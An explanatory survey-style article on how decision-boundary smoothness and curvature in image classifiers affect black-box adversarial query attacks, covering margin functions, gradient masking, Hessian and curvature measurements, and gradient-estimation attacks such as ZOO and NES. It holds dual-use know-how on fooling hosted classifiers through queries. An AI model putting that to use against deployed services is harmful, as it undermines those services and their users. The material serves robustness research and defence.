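# How the smoothness of a classifier's decision boundary affects black-box query attacks and genetic-algorithm search

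## What is a black-box query attack, and what does it mean for a decision boundary to be smooth?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) give the example of VGG-19, an image-recognition network that can correctly label a photograph as a tiger cat and then, after a slight change to the pixel values, label it a bus. An attacker who has a copy of the network can compute which pixels to change, but many attackers can only send inputs to a classifier on someone else's computer and read what comes back. A black-box query attack is a method for finding adversarial examples under that restriction.

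Each query reveals the classifier's output at one point. That output helps an attacker choose the next query only if outputs at neighbouring points are related. This relation is usually called "smoothness", but researchers use the word for at least four different properties, and a classifier can have one without the others.

### The margin function and the decision boundary

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers x and returns a score for each class. For an image, the numbers are pixel intensities, usually scaled between 0 and 1. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 of them. The scores may be logits, which are the raw outputs of a network's last layer, or probabilities, which the softmax function computes from the logits so that they are positive and add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

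The quantity that matters most to an attacker is the margin function:

F(x) = score of the correct class − highest score of any other class

If "cat" is correct and the scores are 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, then F is 0.5. If an alteration changes the scores to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, then F is −0.05 and the classifier is wrong. F is positive while the classifier is right, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where F(x) = 0 and the predicted class changes. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) try to lower this same function. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the opposite sign, so a positive value means the attack has succeeded.

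A perturbation is the change the attacker adds to x, and most studies limit its size with one of two norms. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. A common L-infinity limit for small colour images is 0.031, about 8 steps on a 256-step intensity scale. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 numbers by this amount has an L2 length of about 1.7, so distances in the two norms cannot be compared directly.

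The boundary distance of an input is the length of the smallest change that takes it across the decision boundary. A successful attack shows that this distance is no greater than the length of the change it found, while a failed attack shows nothing about the distance. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) points out that a successful attack therefore gives an upper bound, but a security guarantee needs a lower bound.

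An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one class that the attacker picks in advance. The relevant boundary for a targeted attack is therefore the edge of that class's region, which is never closer to the original input than the nearest boundary and is often much farther away.

### What the attacker can ask, and what comes back

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the whole network and can compute the gradient of F, a vector pointing in the direction in which F rises fastest. Stepping the opposite way lowers F. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't have the gradient and has a query budget, the number of queries available for one input. Chen and colleagues (2019) gave practical reasons for this limit. Google's vision service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, providers charge for each query, and a provider can treat a long run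 of near-identical images as fraud. However, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, that an attacker who holds the model in encrypted form on their own hardware can query it without limit.

Score-based attacks require the service to return its scores, so that the attacker can calculate F at every point queried. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) describe the standard loop in *Dashed Line Defense*. The attacker proposes an altered input within the size limit, queries it, keeps it if F has fallen, and repeats until F drops below zero or the query budget runs out. Other score-based attacks query a cluster of points around the current input and estimate the gradient from the differences in F.

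Label-only attacks, which many papers call decision-based or hard-label, use only the predicted class, so the attacker learns the sign of F but not its size. Far from the boundary every reply is the same, so these attacks usually start from a heavily altered input that the classifier already gets wrong, then work back along the boundary towards the original. They need more queries because each reply gives them less information. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) contrasts score-based attacks that can succeed with only dozens of queries with label-only attacks that need thousands, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts the label-only figure at up to tens of thousands.

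Many real services return scores for only the top few classes. This extra information helps an attack only if its algorithm can use it. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack, a strong score-based method, to targeted attacks on a service that reveals only the top class and its confidence. With up to 100,000 queries, the adapted attack mostly did worse than SignFlip, a label-only attack that ignores the confidence value.

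In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and hopes that they also fool the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, queried a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, trained a substitute on the labels it returned, and used the substitute's gradients to craft adversarial examples. The hosted classifier misclassified 84.24% of them. A transfer attack's success depends on how closely the two models resemble each other, and the target's smoothness matters much less directly than it does for a query attack.

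### Four properties that go by the name of smoothness

The weakest of the four is continuity of the scores, which means that a small enough change in the input changes the output by an arbitrarily small amount. A continuous function can still be arbitrarily steep.

Lipschitz continuity is a stronger property that limits how fast the scores can change. A function F is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant M such that |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ M‖x − y‖ for all pairs of inputs. Since F is zero at the boundary, the boundary must be at least F(x)/M away from x. With a margin F(x) of 0.5 and M = 2, no perturbation shorter than 0.25 can succeed, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

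Attack theory relies most on a bound on how fast the gradient changes. The gradient-Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which ‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. When L is small, the slope at the current input predicts F well some distance away. A straight-line prediction at distance r is wrong by at most Lr²/2, which is 0.02 when L = 4 and r = 0.1. Andriushchenko and colleagues call this property "L-smooth" and use it in their convergence proof. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) lists it as an assumption separate from Lipschitz scores. The distinction matters for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. These networks have continuous logits and a finite M, but their slope jumps at every kink, so they have no finite L, and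 theorems that assume one describe them only approximately.

Finally, a smooth boundary can mean one with low curvature, which depends only on the shape of the set F(x) = 0 and not on the scores elsewhere. A flat boundary has zero curvature. Label-only attackers rely on low curvature because they estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary from the labels of points scattered around it. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, argues that most work on "curvature" measures the curvature of the loss or the scores instead, which is easier to compute. A later example is *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), which defines curvature as the bending of the boundary but approximates it from second derivatives of the loss.

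A simple example shows how much these properties can differ. Let F be linear with slope 1, so that its boundary is flat and L is zero. Now replace F with tanh(1000F). The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero at zero, so the new margin has the same sign as the old one at every input. The boundary therefore stays where it was, and a label-only attacker could not tell the two classifiers apart. The score, however, now changes steeply near the boundary and is almost constant elsewhere. Where F is 0.01, tanh(1000F) is already within five billionths of 1, and the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks rounds it to exactly 1. With unlimited precision, an attacker who compares two scores in this flat region could still see which was lower, but in practice both round to 1 and the comparison is a tie.

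Rounding the scores to fixed steps also breaks continuity. If we round the linear F up to the next multiple of 0.01, its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. The boundary stays flat and moves by at most 0.01.

| | Linear F | tanh(1000F) | F in steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous scores | yes | yes | no |
| Fastest change of scores (M) | 1 | 1,000 | no bound |
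| Fastest change of gradient (L) | 0 | about 770,000 | no bound |
| Boundary curvature | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Goodfellow's version rounds each number in the input, rather than the scores, to one of 255 levels per unit before the network receives it. This also removes the slope almost everywhere and barely changes the predictions, but it makes the boundary jagged at the scale of a single intensity step. Label-only attackers therefore face a slightly rough boundary instead of the flat one that remains when only the scores are rounded.

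A function can also be very smooth as measured by L and still have a sharply curved boundary. For example, F(x) = 0.001(‖x‖² − 0.0001) has an L of just 0.002, but its boundary is a sphere of radius 0.01, with negative scores only inside. The gradient near this boundary is so small that even a tiny change in it can greatly alter its direction. Chen and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the size of the gradient on the boundary never falls below some positive constant. L also depends on the units of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies L by ten, but doesn't change the labels or the boundary.

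A two-class network with very large logits produces the same cliff as the tanh example, because the gap between its two probabilities is exactly the tanh of half the gap between its logits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published ten-class image classifier for which the computed gradient of the usual loss was zero in almost every coordinate, so a standard white-box attack made no progress. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any predictions, gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of the classifier's robustness.

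### Near or far, easy or hard to find

An attack can fail because no misclassified input lies within the size limit, or because there is one and the search misses it. Suppose an attacker may make L2 changes of up to 0.5 and send 1,000 queries, and faces four classifiers that differ in both respects:

| | Boundary easy to find | Boundary hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary near (distance 0.2) | attack succeeds | attack fails, though a misclassified input is within reach |
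| Boundary far (distance 2) | attack fails, as nothing is within reach | attack fails, as nothing is within reach |

The attack fails in three of the four cells, and the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs for which an attack finds a misclassified version within its limits, doesn't distinguish between these failures. They mean very different things for a defender. If the boundary is near but hard to find, a better algorithm or a larger budget can break the classifier with no change in the size limit. If the boundary is far, no algorithm can succeed within the size limit, but raising it to 3 will let the attack succeed against the classifier whose boundary is easy to find.

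Adversarial training, which means training a classifier on inputs that an attack has altered, is the most important candidate for the far-but-easy cell. *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword* (2021) argues that it moves the boundary farther from the inputs and also flattens it, so label-only attackers can estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary more accurately. If the original boundary was near the inputs, the tanh classifier's boundary is also near, but it is hard for a score-based attacker to find. A label-only attacker can find it as easily as before, so whether a boundary is "hard to find" depends on the kind of attack.

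Query counts also mix the distance to the boundary with the difficulty of the search. The benchmark study *BlackboxBench* (2023) found that the images on which attacks failed or needed very many queries tended to lie far from the boundary. An attack needs more steps to cover a longer distance, even when the boundary is smooth. A fair test of whether smoothness helps the search therefore has to hold boundary distance fixed, or at least measure it.

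### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a classifier look robust when misclassified inputs are close by but hard to find. The attack fails because the slope it tries to follow is zero, is noisy or points the wrong way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that showed no sign of masking, and it kept 47% accuracy in their tests.

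They also list signs that the gradient is probably misleading. One is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker has all the same information and more. Another is random sampling that finds adversarial examples a gradient attack missed, and a third is an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

Query attacks can get around gradient masking, but not always. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that masking does not affect Square Attack, because it makes large changes and never uses the local gradient. This is convincing when the gradient is misleading only over tiny distances, but less so when a plateau is wider than the attack's steps, because every comparison then ends in a tie. Brendel and colleagues had already warned that a plateau with sharp edges defeats both the gradient and numerical estimates of it, which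 was part of their case for attacks that use only labels.

Papernot and colleagues, who introduced the term gradient masking, describe some masking defences as ones that "smooth the decision surface". They mean that the defence flattens the scores around each training input, which gives an attacker little information. Such a plateau is smooth by the first three definitions for as long as the attacker stays on it, but it is useless for search. A small L keeps an estimate of the slope accurate, which doesn't help the attacker where there is no slope.

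## How is the smoothness of a trained classifier measured?

Researchers usually measure smoothness with white-box methods, which start from gradients computed on a copy of the network. In the table below, f is the list of scores, F is the margin function and ℓ is the loss, which training lowers. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

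| Measure | Formula | Gradient computations per input |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | largest ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for x′ within distance r of x | about 10 for a short search |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | the λ of largest absolute value with Hv = λv | one for each round of power iteration, plus one |
| Gradient change over a step h | ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖ / h | 2 |
| Principal curvatures of the boundary | eigenvalues of the Hessian of F on the tangent plane, divided by ‖∇F‖ | about 3,072 for a small colour image, after a search for a boundary point |

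### Local Lipschitz estimates

The Lipschitz constant M limits how steep the scores can be anywhere. An attacker works near one input, so researchers usually want a local version. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) defines the local constant as the largest value of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖ over all pairs of points in a ball of chosen radius around the input. For a single differentiable score, this constant equals the largest gradient norm in the ball, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.

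Computing M exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, according to *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018), so no known algorithm finishes in reasonable time on every such network. With three layers, even approximating M within a fixed factor is NP-hard, as *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out.

Researchers therefore compute bounds instead. The upper bound that takes the least computation is the product of the largest stretch each layer can apply to its input. If each of 20 layers can at most double a length, the bound is 2²⁰, or about a million, although an input is unlikely to be stretched by the maximum in every layer. Luo and colleagues list tighter methods, including one that is exact for ReLU networks on a bounded region, but these take far more computation. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) tightens its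 estimate at each layer by calculating which values that layer can reach from inputs in the chosen ball.

The alternative is to search for the pair of points between which the scores change most steeply. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) started from each test image, took ten gradient steps that increased the ratio in the table, and averaged the results. They measured the change in the scores as a sum of absolute changes and the change in the image in the L-infinity norm. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, with a radius of 0.031, the average was 425.71 for an ordinarily trained network and 26.23 for an adversarially trained one. A third network, trained with a penalty on its gradients, averaged 28.53 but was only 21% accurate under attack, compared with 44% for the adversarially trained network,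 so a low value doesn't guarantee robustness.

A search can miss the point where the margin is steepest. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) tried to correct for this with a score called CLEVER. CLEVER samples the margin's gradient at random points in the ball, then estimates the largest gradient norm using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Dividing F(x) by that estimate gives an estimated lower bound on the distance to the boundary.

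Goodfellow showed that gradient masking makes this estimate too large. The tanh(1000F) classifier from the previous section shows why. Suppose an input is 0.2 from the boundary, and points are sampled uniformly from a ball of radius 0.5 around it. In 3,072 dimensions, these points typically move only about 0.009 in any given direction, so practically none come near the boundary, where the slope is 1,000. Every sampled gradient is close to zero, which makes the estimated M close to zero and the estimated distance to the boundary much larger than 0.2.

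Even an exact M would be a poor guide to how easy a search is. A linear function with slope 1,000 has a large M, but its gradient is the same everywhere, so an attacker needs to estimate it only once.

### The Hessian and power iteration

Second derivatives determine how quickly the gradient changes. The Hessian H of a function of d inputs is the d by d matrix of its second derivatives. If v is an eigenvector of length one, with Hv = λv, then a short step of length t along v changes the gradient by about λtv. The largest absolute value among the eigenvalues is therefore the fastest rate at which the gradient changes at that point. For a function with continuous second derivatives, the gradient-Lipschitz constant L over a ball is the largest such rate anywhere in the ball.

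For a small colour image the Hessian has 3,072², or about 9.4 million, entries. Filling it in takes one backward pass through the network for every input number, which *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls unfeasible for larger images. Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue without building the table. It starts from a random vector v, computes Hv, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the part of v that lies along the top eigenvector more than any other part. If the two largest eigenvalues are 10 and 2, each round increases the ratio between those two parts fivefold, and after five rounds it has grown 3,125 times. The length of Hv then approaches the size of the largest eigenvalue. The product itself needs only gradients:

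Hv ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hv) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h, for a small step h

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used this approximation to compute all the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian at 100 random test images. Only a few were large, and they shrank strongly after the researchers trained the network further on adversarial examples. The gradient pointed roughly along the most curved direction. The cosine of the angle between the two averaged 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The researchers could therefore measure curvature with less computation by using the gradient instead of searching for the top eigenvector. They took the sign of each gradient entry, scaled the result to length one, and measured the gradient change along that direction, which takes two backward passes.

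The same paper links the curvature of the loss to boundary distance. Let g be the gradient of the loss, c the rise in loss needed for a misclassification, and ν the largest eigenvalue, assumed positive. If a quadratic function describes the loss well, then

boundary distance ≥ (‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = c = 1, this lower bound is close to 1 when ν is near zero and 0.5 when ν = 4. A flatter loss therefore tends to come with a more distant boundary, but only when the slope and the required rise stay fixed. This makes the effects of flatness and distance hard to separate. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, states that curved boundaries aren't generally easier to attack, because fooling a classifier depends on the distance to the boundary.

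The largest weakness of the loss Hessian is that it mixes the shape of the network's function with the shape of the loss formula. Suppose a two-class network has a flat boundary and a gap m between its logits that grows by 1 per unit of distance from the boundary. Neither the boundary nor m has any curvature, but the loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), has a second derivative of 0.25 at the boundary and about 0.105 at a point 2 units away from it. Multiplying the logits by ten changes these values to 25 and about 0.0000002 without changing any predictions. By this measure, the network appears a hundred times rougher at the boundary and about half a million times smoother at the other point.

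*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) instead uses the Hessian of the margin function, which is the difference between two class scores. This also has the advantage that any curvature the two scores share cancels out. The measure still depends on the units of the scores.

### Why a ReLU network needs a stated length scale

The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear in the input. Their Hessian is zero inside each piece and undefined where two pieces meet. A program that computes second derivatives almost never evaluates them at a point where pieces meet, so it returns zero even though the slope may change at thousands of places nearby. The Hessian of the loss is usually nonzero because the softmax and the logarithm are curved, but it also leaves out the changes in slope between pieces.

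A one-dimensional example shows how to recover the bending. Take the smooth curve t²/2, whose second derivative is 1 everywhere, and replace it with straight segments that join every 0.01. The slope now jumps by 0.01 at each join and is constant in between. Dividing the change in slope by the step gives different answers for different steps:

| Step h | Joins crossed | Change in slope divided by h |
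|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | almost never any | 0 |
| 0.001 | one, from a tenth of starting points | 10 there, 0 elsewhere |
| 0.1 | ten | 1 |

Only the longest step recovers the curvature of the original curve. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose a finite h for this reason, arguing that the limit h → 0 may capture very local variations that are irrelevant to an adversary. *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* (2024) justifies its finite step similarly.

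A roughness figure means little without the step size h used to measure it. For example, the single-variable margin function t + 0.0001 sin(1000t) has small ripples, while t + 2.5t² bends steadily. The second derivative of the rippled function reaches 100, while that of the bent one is 5 everywhere, so near h = 0 the rippled function measures up to twenty times rougher. At h = 0.1, the bent function measures rougher. Its measure is still 5, while the slope of the rippled function stays between 0.9 and 1.1, so its measure can't exceed 0.2/0.1 = 2.

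Which of these matters more depends on the probe radius, the distance from the current input at which an attack places its test queries. With a probe radius of 0.1, an attacker who starts at t = 0 and assumes a straight line will be wrong by at most 0.0001 on the rippled function and by 0.025 on the bent one. With a much shorter probe, the ripples are the bigger problem. The natural choice for h is therefore the probe radius of the attack being studied. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set h to 1.5 for most of their CIFAR-10 training, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Since their direction vector has length one, this is an L2 step of about 0.006 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. Their measure describes an attack only to the extent that the attack probes at a similar distance.

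A finite-step measurement can also miss changes in the gradient. It compares the gradient at only two points, so it does not detect a ripple between them if the slope has returned to its starting value by the second point, and each measurement covers only one direction.

### The curvature of the boundary itself

At a point on the decision boundary, the gradient of F is perpendicular to the boundary. The tangent plane contains all the directions at right angles to it, d − 1 of them for d inputs. Let n be the gradient scaled to length one, and let P = I − nnᵀ be the matrix that removes the part of any vector lying along n. The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues, on the tangent plane, of

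−P H P / ‖∇F‖

where H is the Hessian of F. The minus sign is a convention that makes the curvature positive where the boundary wraps around the correct class's region.

Take F(x) = R² − ‖x‖², which is positive inside a ball of radius R and zero on its surface:

- The gradient is −2x, and its length on the boundary is 2R.
- The Hessian is −2 times the identity matrix, so every tangent direction is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −2.
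- Each principal curvature is therefore 2/(2R) = 1/R.

A ball of radius 5 has curvature 0.2 in every tangent direction. Multiplying F by 10 changes the Hessian to −20 times the identity and the gradient's length to 20R, so the ratio is still 1/R. The tiny sphere in the previous section has a small L, but its curvature has size 100 because the gradient on its boundary is only 0.00002 long.

Projecting the Hessian onto the boundary's tangent plane matters as much as the division. Let t be the distance from a flat boundary, and let F = t + 5t². The Hessian has an eigenvalue of 10 in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which describes how the slope of F increases as the input moves away. On the tangent plane every eigenvalue is zero, which is correct for a flat boundary.

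In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of flat facets and bends only where they meet. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) gives a formula for the angles between facets and notes that the Lipschitz constant alone can't describe them. Measuring curvature from these angles also requires a length scale. For example, a regular polygon with 100 sides, drawn around a circle of radius 5, turns by 0.063 radians at each corner and has sides about 0.31 long. Dividing the angle by the length gives 0.2, the curvature of the circle, although each side has zero curvature.

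A decision boundary can have corners even when the classifier uses smooth activation functions. For example, where the runner-up class changes from "dog" to "fox", the boundary with "dog" meets the boundary with "fox" at an angle. A curvature computed from the scores of one pair of classes misses that corner. The formula also gives the curvature at only one boundary point, which must be found first, and computing all the principal curvatures there requires the full Hessian.

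### Paiton and colleagues' measurements

The most detailed measurements come from *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, November 2026). They studied a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70, both residual networks (a common design for image recognition) trained on CIFAR-10. Each had an ordinarily trained version and an adversarially trained one. For the curvature analysis, they replaced ReLU units with ELU units, whose slope changes gradually instead of jumping, and reported that this had little effect on accuracy.

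For each of 100 correctly classified test images, ten from each class, they looked for the smallest change that crossed the boundary, then for the smallest one at right angles to the first, then one at right angles to both. They continued until they had 50 directions, which span what they call an adversarial subspace. They also drew 100 random directions inside each subspace and located the boundary along each one by repeatedly halving an interval. Because the search is greedy and approximate, the distances are upper bounds.

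The distance to the boundary grew mostly over the first few dimensions, then slowly and smoothly. Along the first direction, where the boundary is nearest, a change of L2 length 0.25 reduced the ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 95.25% to 1.91%. The same length along the tenth direction reduced it to 10.48%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 90.83% to 79.93% along the first direction and did not fall along the tenth. Paiton and colleagues conclude that misclassified inputs fill large connected regions near an image, and reject the older idea that these inputs are isolated points or lie behind sharp spikes in the boundary.

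They measured curvature for 50 of the images, with ten adversarial directions for each, using the shape operator s. This linear map describes how the perpendicular to the boundary turns as a point moves along the boundary, and its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. To study a subspace, they restricted s to PsPᵀ, where the rows of P are now the chosen directions. Ten directions give a 10 by 10 matrix whose eigenvalues always lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of s.

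With a normalised gradient, the projected-Hessian formula gives exact curvatures once the extra zero eigenvalue, which belongs to the direction perpendicular to the boundary, is discarded. Paiton and colleagues, who derive the operator by writing the boundary as the graph of a function, say that the formula gives wrong curvatures, but their test on spheres doesn't support this. For a circle of radius 0.1, where the curvature is 10, they report an average error of 5 for the formula with a normalised gradient. The projected Hessian of this circle has an eigenvalue of 10 along the tangent and 0 along the perpendicular, so including both gives errors of 0 and 10, which average to 5. The same explanation fits all nine of the spheres they tested. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) does mistakenly print the projection without scaling the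 gradient to length one.

Every boundary point that Paiton and colleagues examined had both positive and negative principal curvatures, so the boundary at these points is saddle-shaped. It curves around the image in some directions and away from it in others. In the ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature near an image tended to be negative. The boundary was also more curved at points between an image and its adversarial example than at points between two test images.

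Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially near the images. This may be partly because it also moved the boundary farther from them. At the boundary point closest to an image, a positive curvature can't exceed one divided by the distance, because a tighter curve would come closer to the image somewhere else. Increasing the distance from 0.1 to 1 lowers this limit from 10 to 1. Negative curvatures have no such limit, so the distance can't account for the whole difference between the two kinds of network.

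Curvature was notably lower in random subspaces than in adversarial ones, and the gap between the two kinds of training was smaller there. Averaging over mostly flat directions would produce both results. Suppose 20 of the 3,071 principal curvatures at a point are 5 and the rest are 0. The expected curvature along a random tangent direction is 20 × 5/3,071, or about 0.03, while the curvature along any of the 20 curved directions is 5.

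Training method affected curvature and distance much more than architecture did. The WideResNet-70 had largely the same curvature profiles as the ResNet-50, although the computation required limited that comparison to 10 images and 8 directions. Networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, showed broadly the same trends, and their distances varied little between five random starts. But all the CIFAR-10 evidence comes from residual networks, with one training run per model. Paiton and colleagues leave ReLU networks to future work, so the finding may not hold for the networks that most attack studies use.

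### Are decision boundaries nearly flat?

Earlier papers often describe the boundary near natural images as almost flat. Fawzi and colleagues computed the boundary's principal curvatures near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two small networks and found that the large majority were close to zero. In *GeoDA*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) cite such work to support their premise that the boundary has "quite low mean curvature", and they base a label-only attack on that premise.

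The newer measurements are compatible with most of this, because the mean curvature can be low even where the boundary curves sharply in some directions. A saddle with curvatures of 5 and −5, for example, has a mean of zero but curves in both directions. Rahmati and colleagues' convergence proof relies on a stricter quantity, which is 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the region and touches the boundary. A sharp curve in a single direction can make this quantity large while the mean stays near zero.

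Fawzi and colleagues also found that the decision boundary curves strongly along a few directions, which different images share. In one network, 0.64 of an adversarial perturbation's length lay within 200 such directions, compared with 0.25 for random noise. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) reports that changes along the flat directions barely affect the scores, while the network uses the curved ones to distinguish classes. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) reports that perturbations that fool a network on most images also lie along shared, highly curved directions.

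The papers may not agree on the sign of the curvature. Fawzi and colleagues also report a bias towards negative values, but their printed formula has no minus sign, so a sphere around the correct class has curvature −1/R instead of 1/R. Read literally, "negative" in their paper means that the boundary wraps around the image, whereas in Paiton and colleagues' paper it means that the boundary bends away.

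The curvature an attacker encounters therefore depends on the directions of the queries. Random steps through all 3,072 pixel values sample mostly flat directions, but an attack restricted to a small subspace may encounter much more curvature if that subspace contains the directions to which the network is sensitive.

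## Why do smooth scores give an attacker better guesses?

A score-based attacker can't compute the gradient of the margin function F, but can estimate its slope by comparing scores at nearby points. Let u be a direction of length one and μ the probe radius. The attacker queries x and x + μu, then calculates

[F(x + μu) − F(x)] / μ

This is the average slope between the two points, but the attacker wants the slope at x, which is ∇F(x)·u. At a distance t from x, the slope can differ from the slope at x by at most Lt, where L is the gradient-Lipschitz constant. Averaging Lt over all distances from 0 to μ gives μL/2, so the estimate is within μL/2 of the true slope. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) bases its proofs on the same inequality.

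Suppose the true slope is 0.1 and μ is 0.01. If L is 1, the error is at most 0.005, so the estimate lies between 0.095 and 0.105. If L is 100, the error can reach 0.5 and the estimate can be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6, so its sign may be wrong. The sign is wrong, for example, if F changes by 0.1t − 50t² at distance t along u. F rises at first, but at t = 0.01 it is 0.004 below its starting value, which gives an estimated slope of −0.4.

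*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), an early attack of this type, queries on both sides of x and divides F(x + μu) − F(x − μu) by 2μ. Steady curvature cancels out, so the estimate in the example above is exactly 0.1. But the worst case is no better. If F changes by 0.1t − 50t|t|, so that the curvature reverses at x, the two-sided estimate is again −0.4.

### Choosing the probe radius

A smaller μ reduces the error from curvature but magnifies any error in the scores. If rounding or noise changes each value of F by up to e, the one-sided estimate can shift by up to 2e/μ. The total error is then at most μL/2 + 2e/μ. This sum is smallest at μ = 2√(e/L), where it equals 2√(eL).

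For example, a service that rounds its scores to four decimal places can make F wrong by 0.0001, because F is the difference between two scores:

| | L = 1 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe radius μ | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Largest error in the estimated slope | 0.02 | 0.2 |

When L is 100, no probe radius guarantees the right sign for a slope of 0.1. An attacker who doesn't know L also has to find a good μ by trial and error.

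### Estimating a gradient with hundreds of thousands of entries

Inception-v3, an image classifier that takes 299 by 299 pixel colour images, has 268,203 input numbers. Estimating a single gradient with two queries per number would take 536,406 queries. ZOO avoids this by randomly picking 128 input numbers at a time, estimating their slopes, and updating them immediately. It can also search for a 32 by 32 pixel pattern and enlarge it to cover the image, which leaves only 3,072 unknowns.

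ZOO compares the logarithms of probabilities instead of the probabilities. If the correct class has a probability of 0.99999 and the runner-up has 0.00001, doubling the runner-up's probability lowers the difference between the probabilities by just 0.00002, but it lowers the difference between their logarithms by 0.69. The log difference equals the gap between the logits, so an attacker who receives precise probabilities can undo the flattening that softmax causes.

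With one more query, at x itself, ZOO can estimate the second derivative for each input number. Chen and colleagues used it for Newton's method, which jumps to the minimum estimated from the slope and curvature, but a method that used only slopes was faster. Rounding may be part of the reason. ZOO's probe radius is 0.0001, and the formula for the second derivative divides by the square of that radius. An error of one ten-millionth in each score, about the precision of 32-bit arithmetic for numbers near 1, can shift the estimated slope by 0.001 and the second derivative by 40.

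Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the input numbers at once. Their attack uses natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that estimates a gradient from random samples. It draws a vector δ of normally distributed random numbers, queries x + σδ and x − σδ, and multiplies δ by the difference between the two scores. Averaging over k such pairs gives

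∇F ≈ (1/2kσ) Σ [F(x + σδᵢ) − F(x − σδᵢ)] δᵢ

On average, this formula gives the gradient of a blurred version of F, whose value at x is the mean of F over a cloud of points around x. Blurring removes ripples that are narrow compared with the cloud. The slope of the rippled function from the previous section, t + 0.0001 sin(1000t), swings between 0.9 and 1.1. A cloud with σ = 0.003 reduces that swing to about 1% of its original size, and one with σ = 0.001 reduces it to 61%. Blurring also gives ReLU networks a finite L, which they otherwise lack. If F's rate of change never exceeds M, the L of the blurred function is at most about 0.8M/σ.

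Ilyas and colleagues set σ to 0.001, so each probe changes all 268,203 numbers in the image by about 0.001 and moves the image an L2 distance of about 0.5. ZOO changes one number by 0.0001, so its probe radius is about 5,000 times shorter. The two attacks are therefore affected by roughness at very different scales on the same network.

The attack tried to make the classifier assign each of 1,000 images to a randomly chosen target class, while changing no pixel value by more than 0.05. It succeeded on 99.2% of them, with a median of 11,550 queries. Each gradient estimate used 50 test points, two along each of 25 random directions. In 268,203 dimensions, such an estimate is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, even if F is perfectly linear. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about √(25/268,203), or 0.01.

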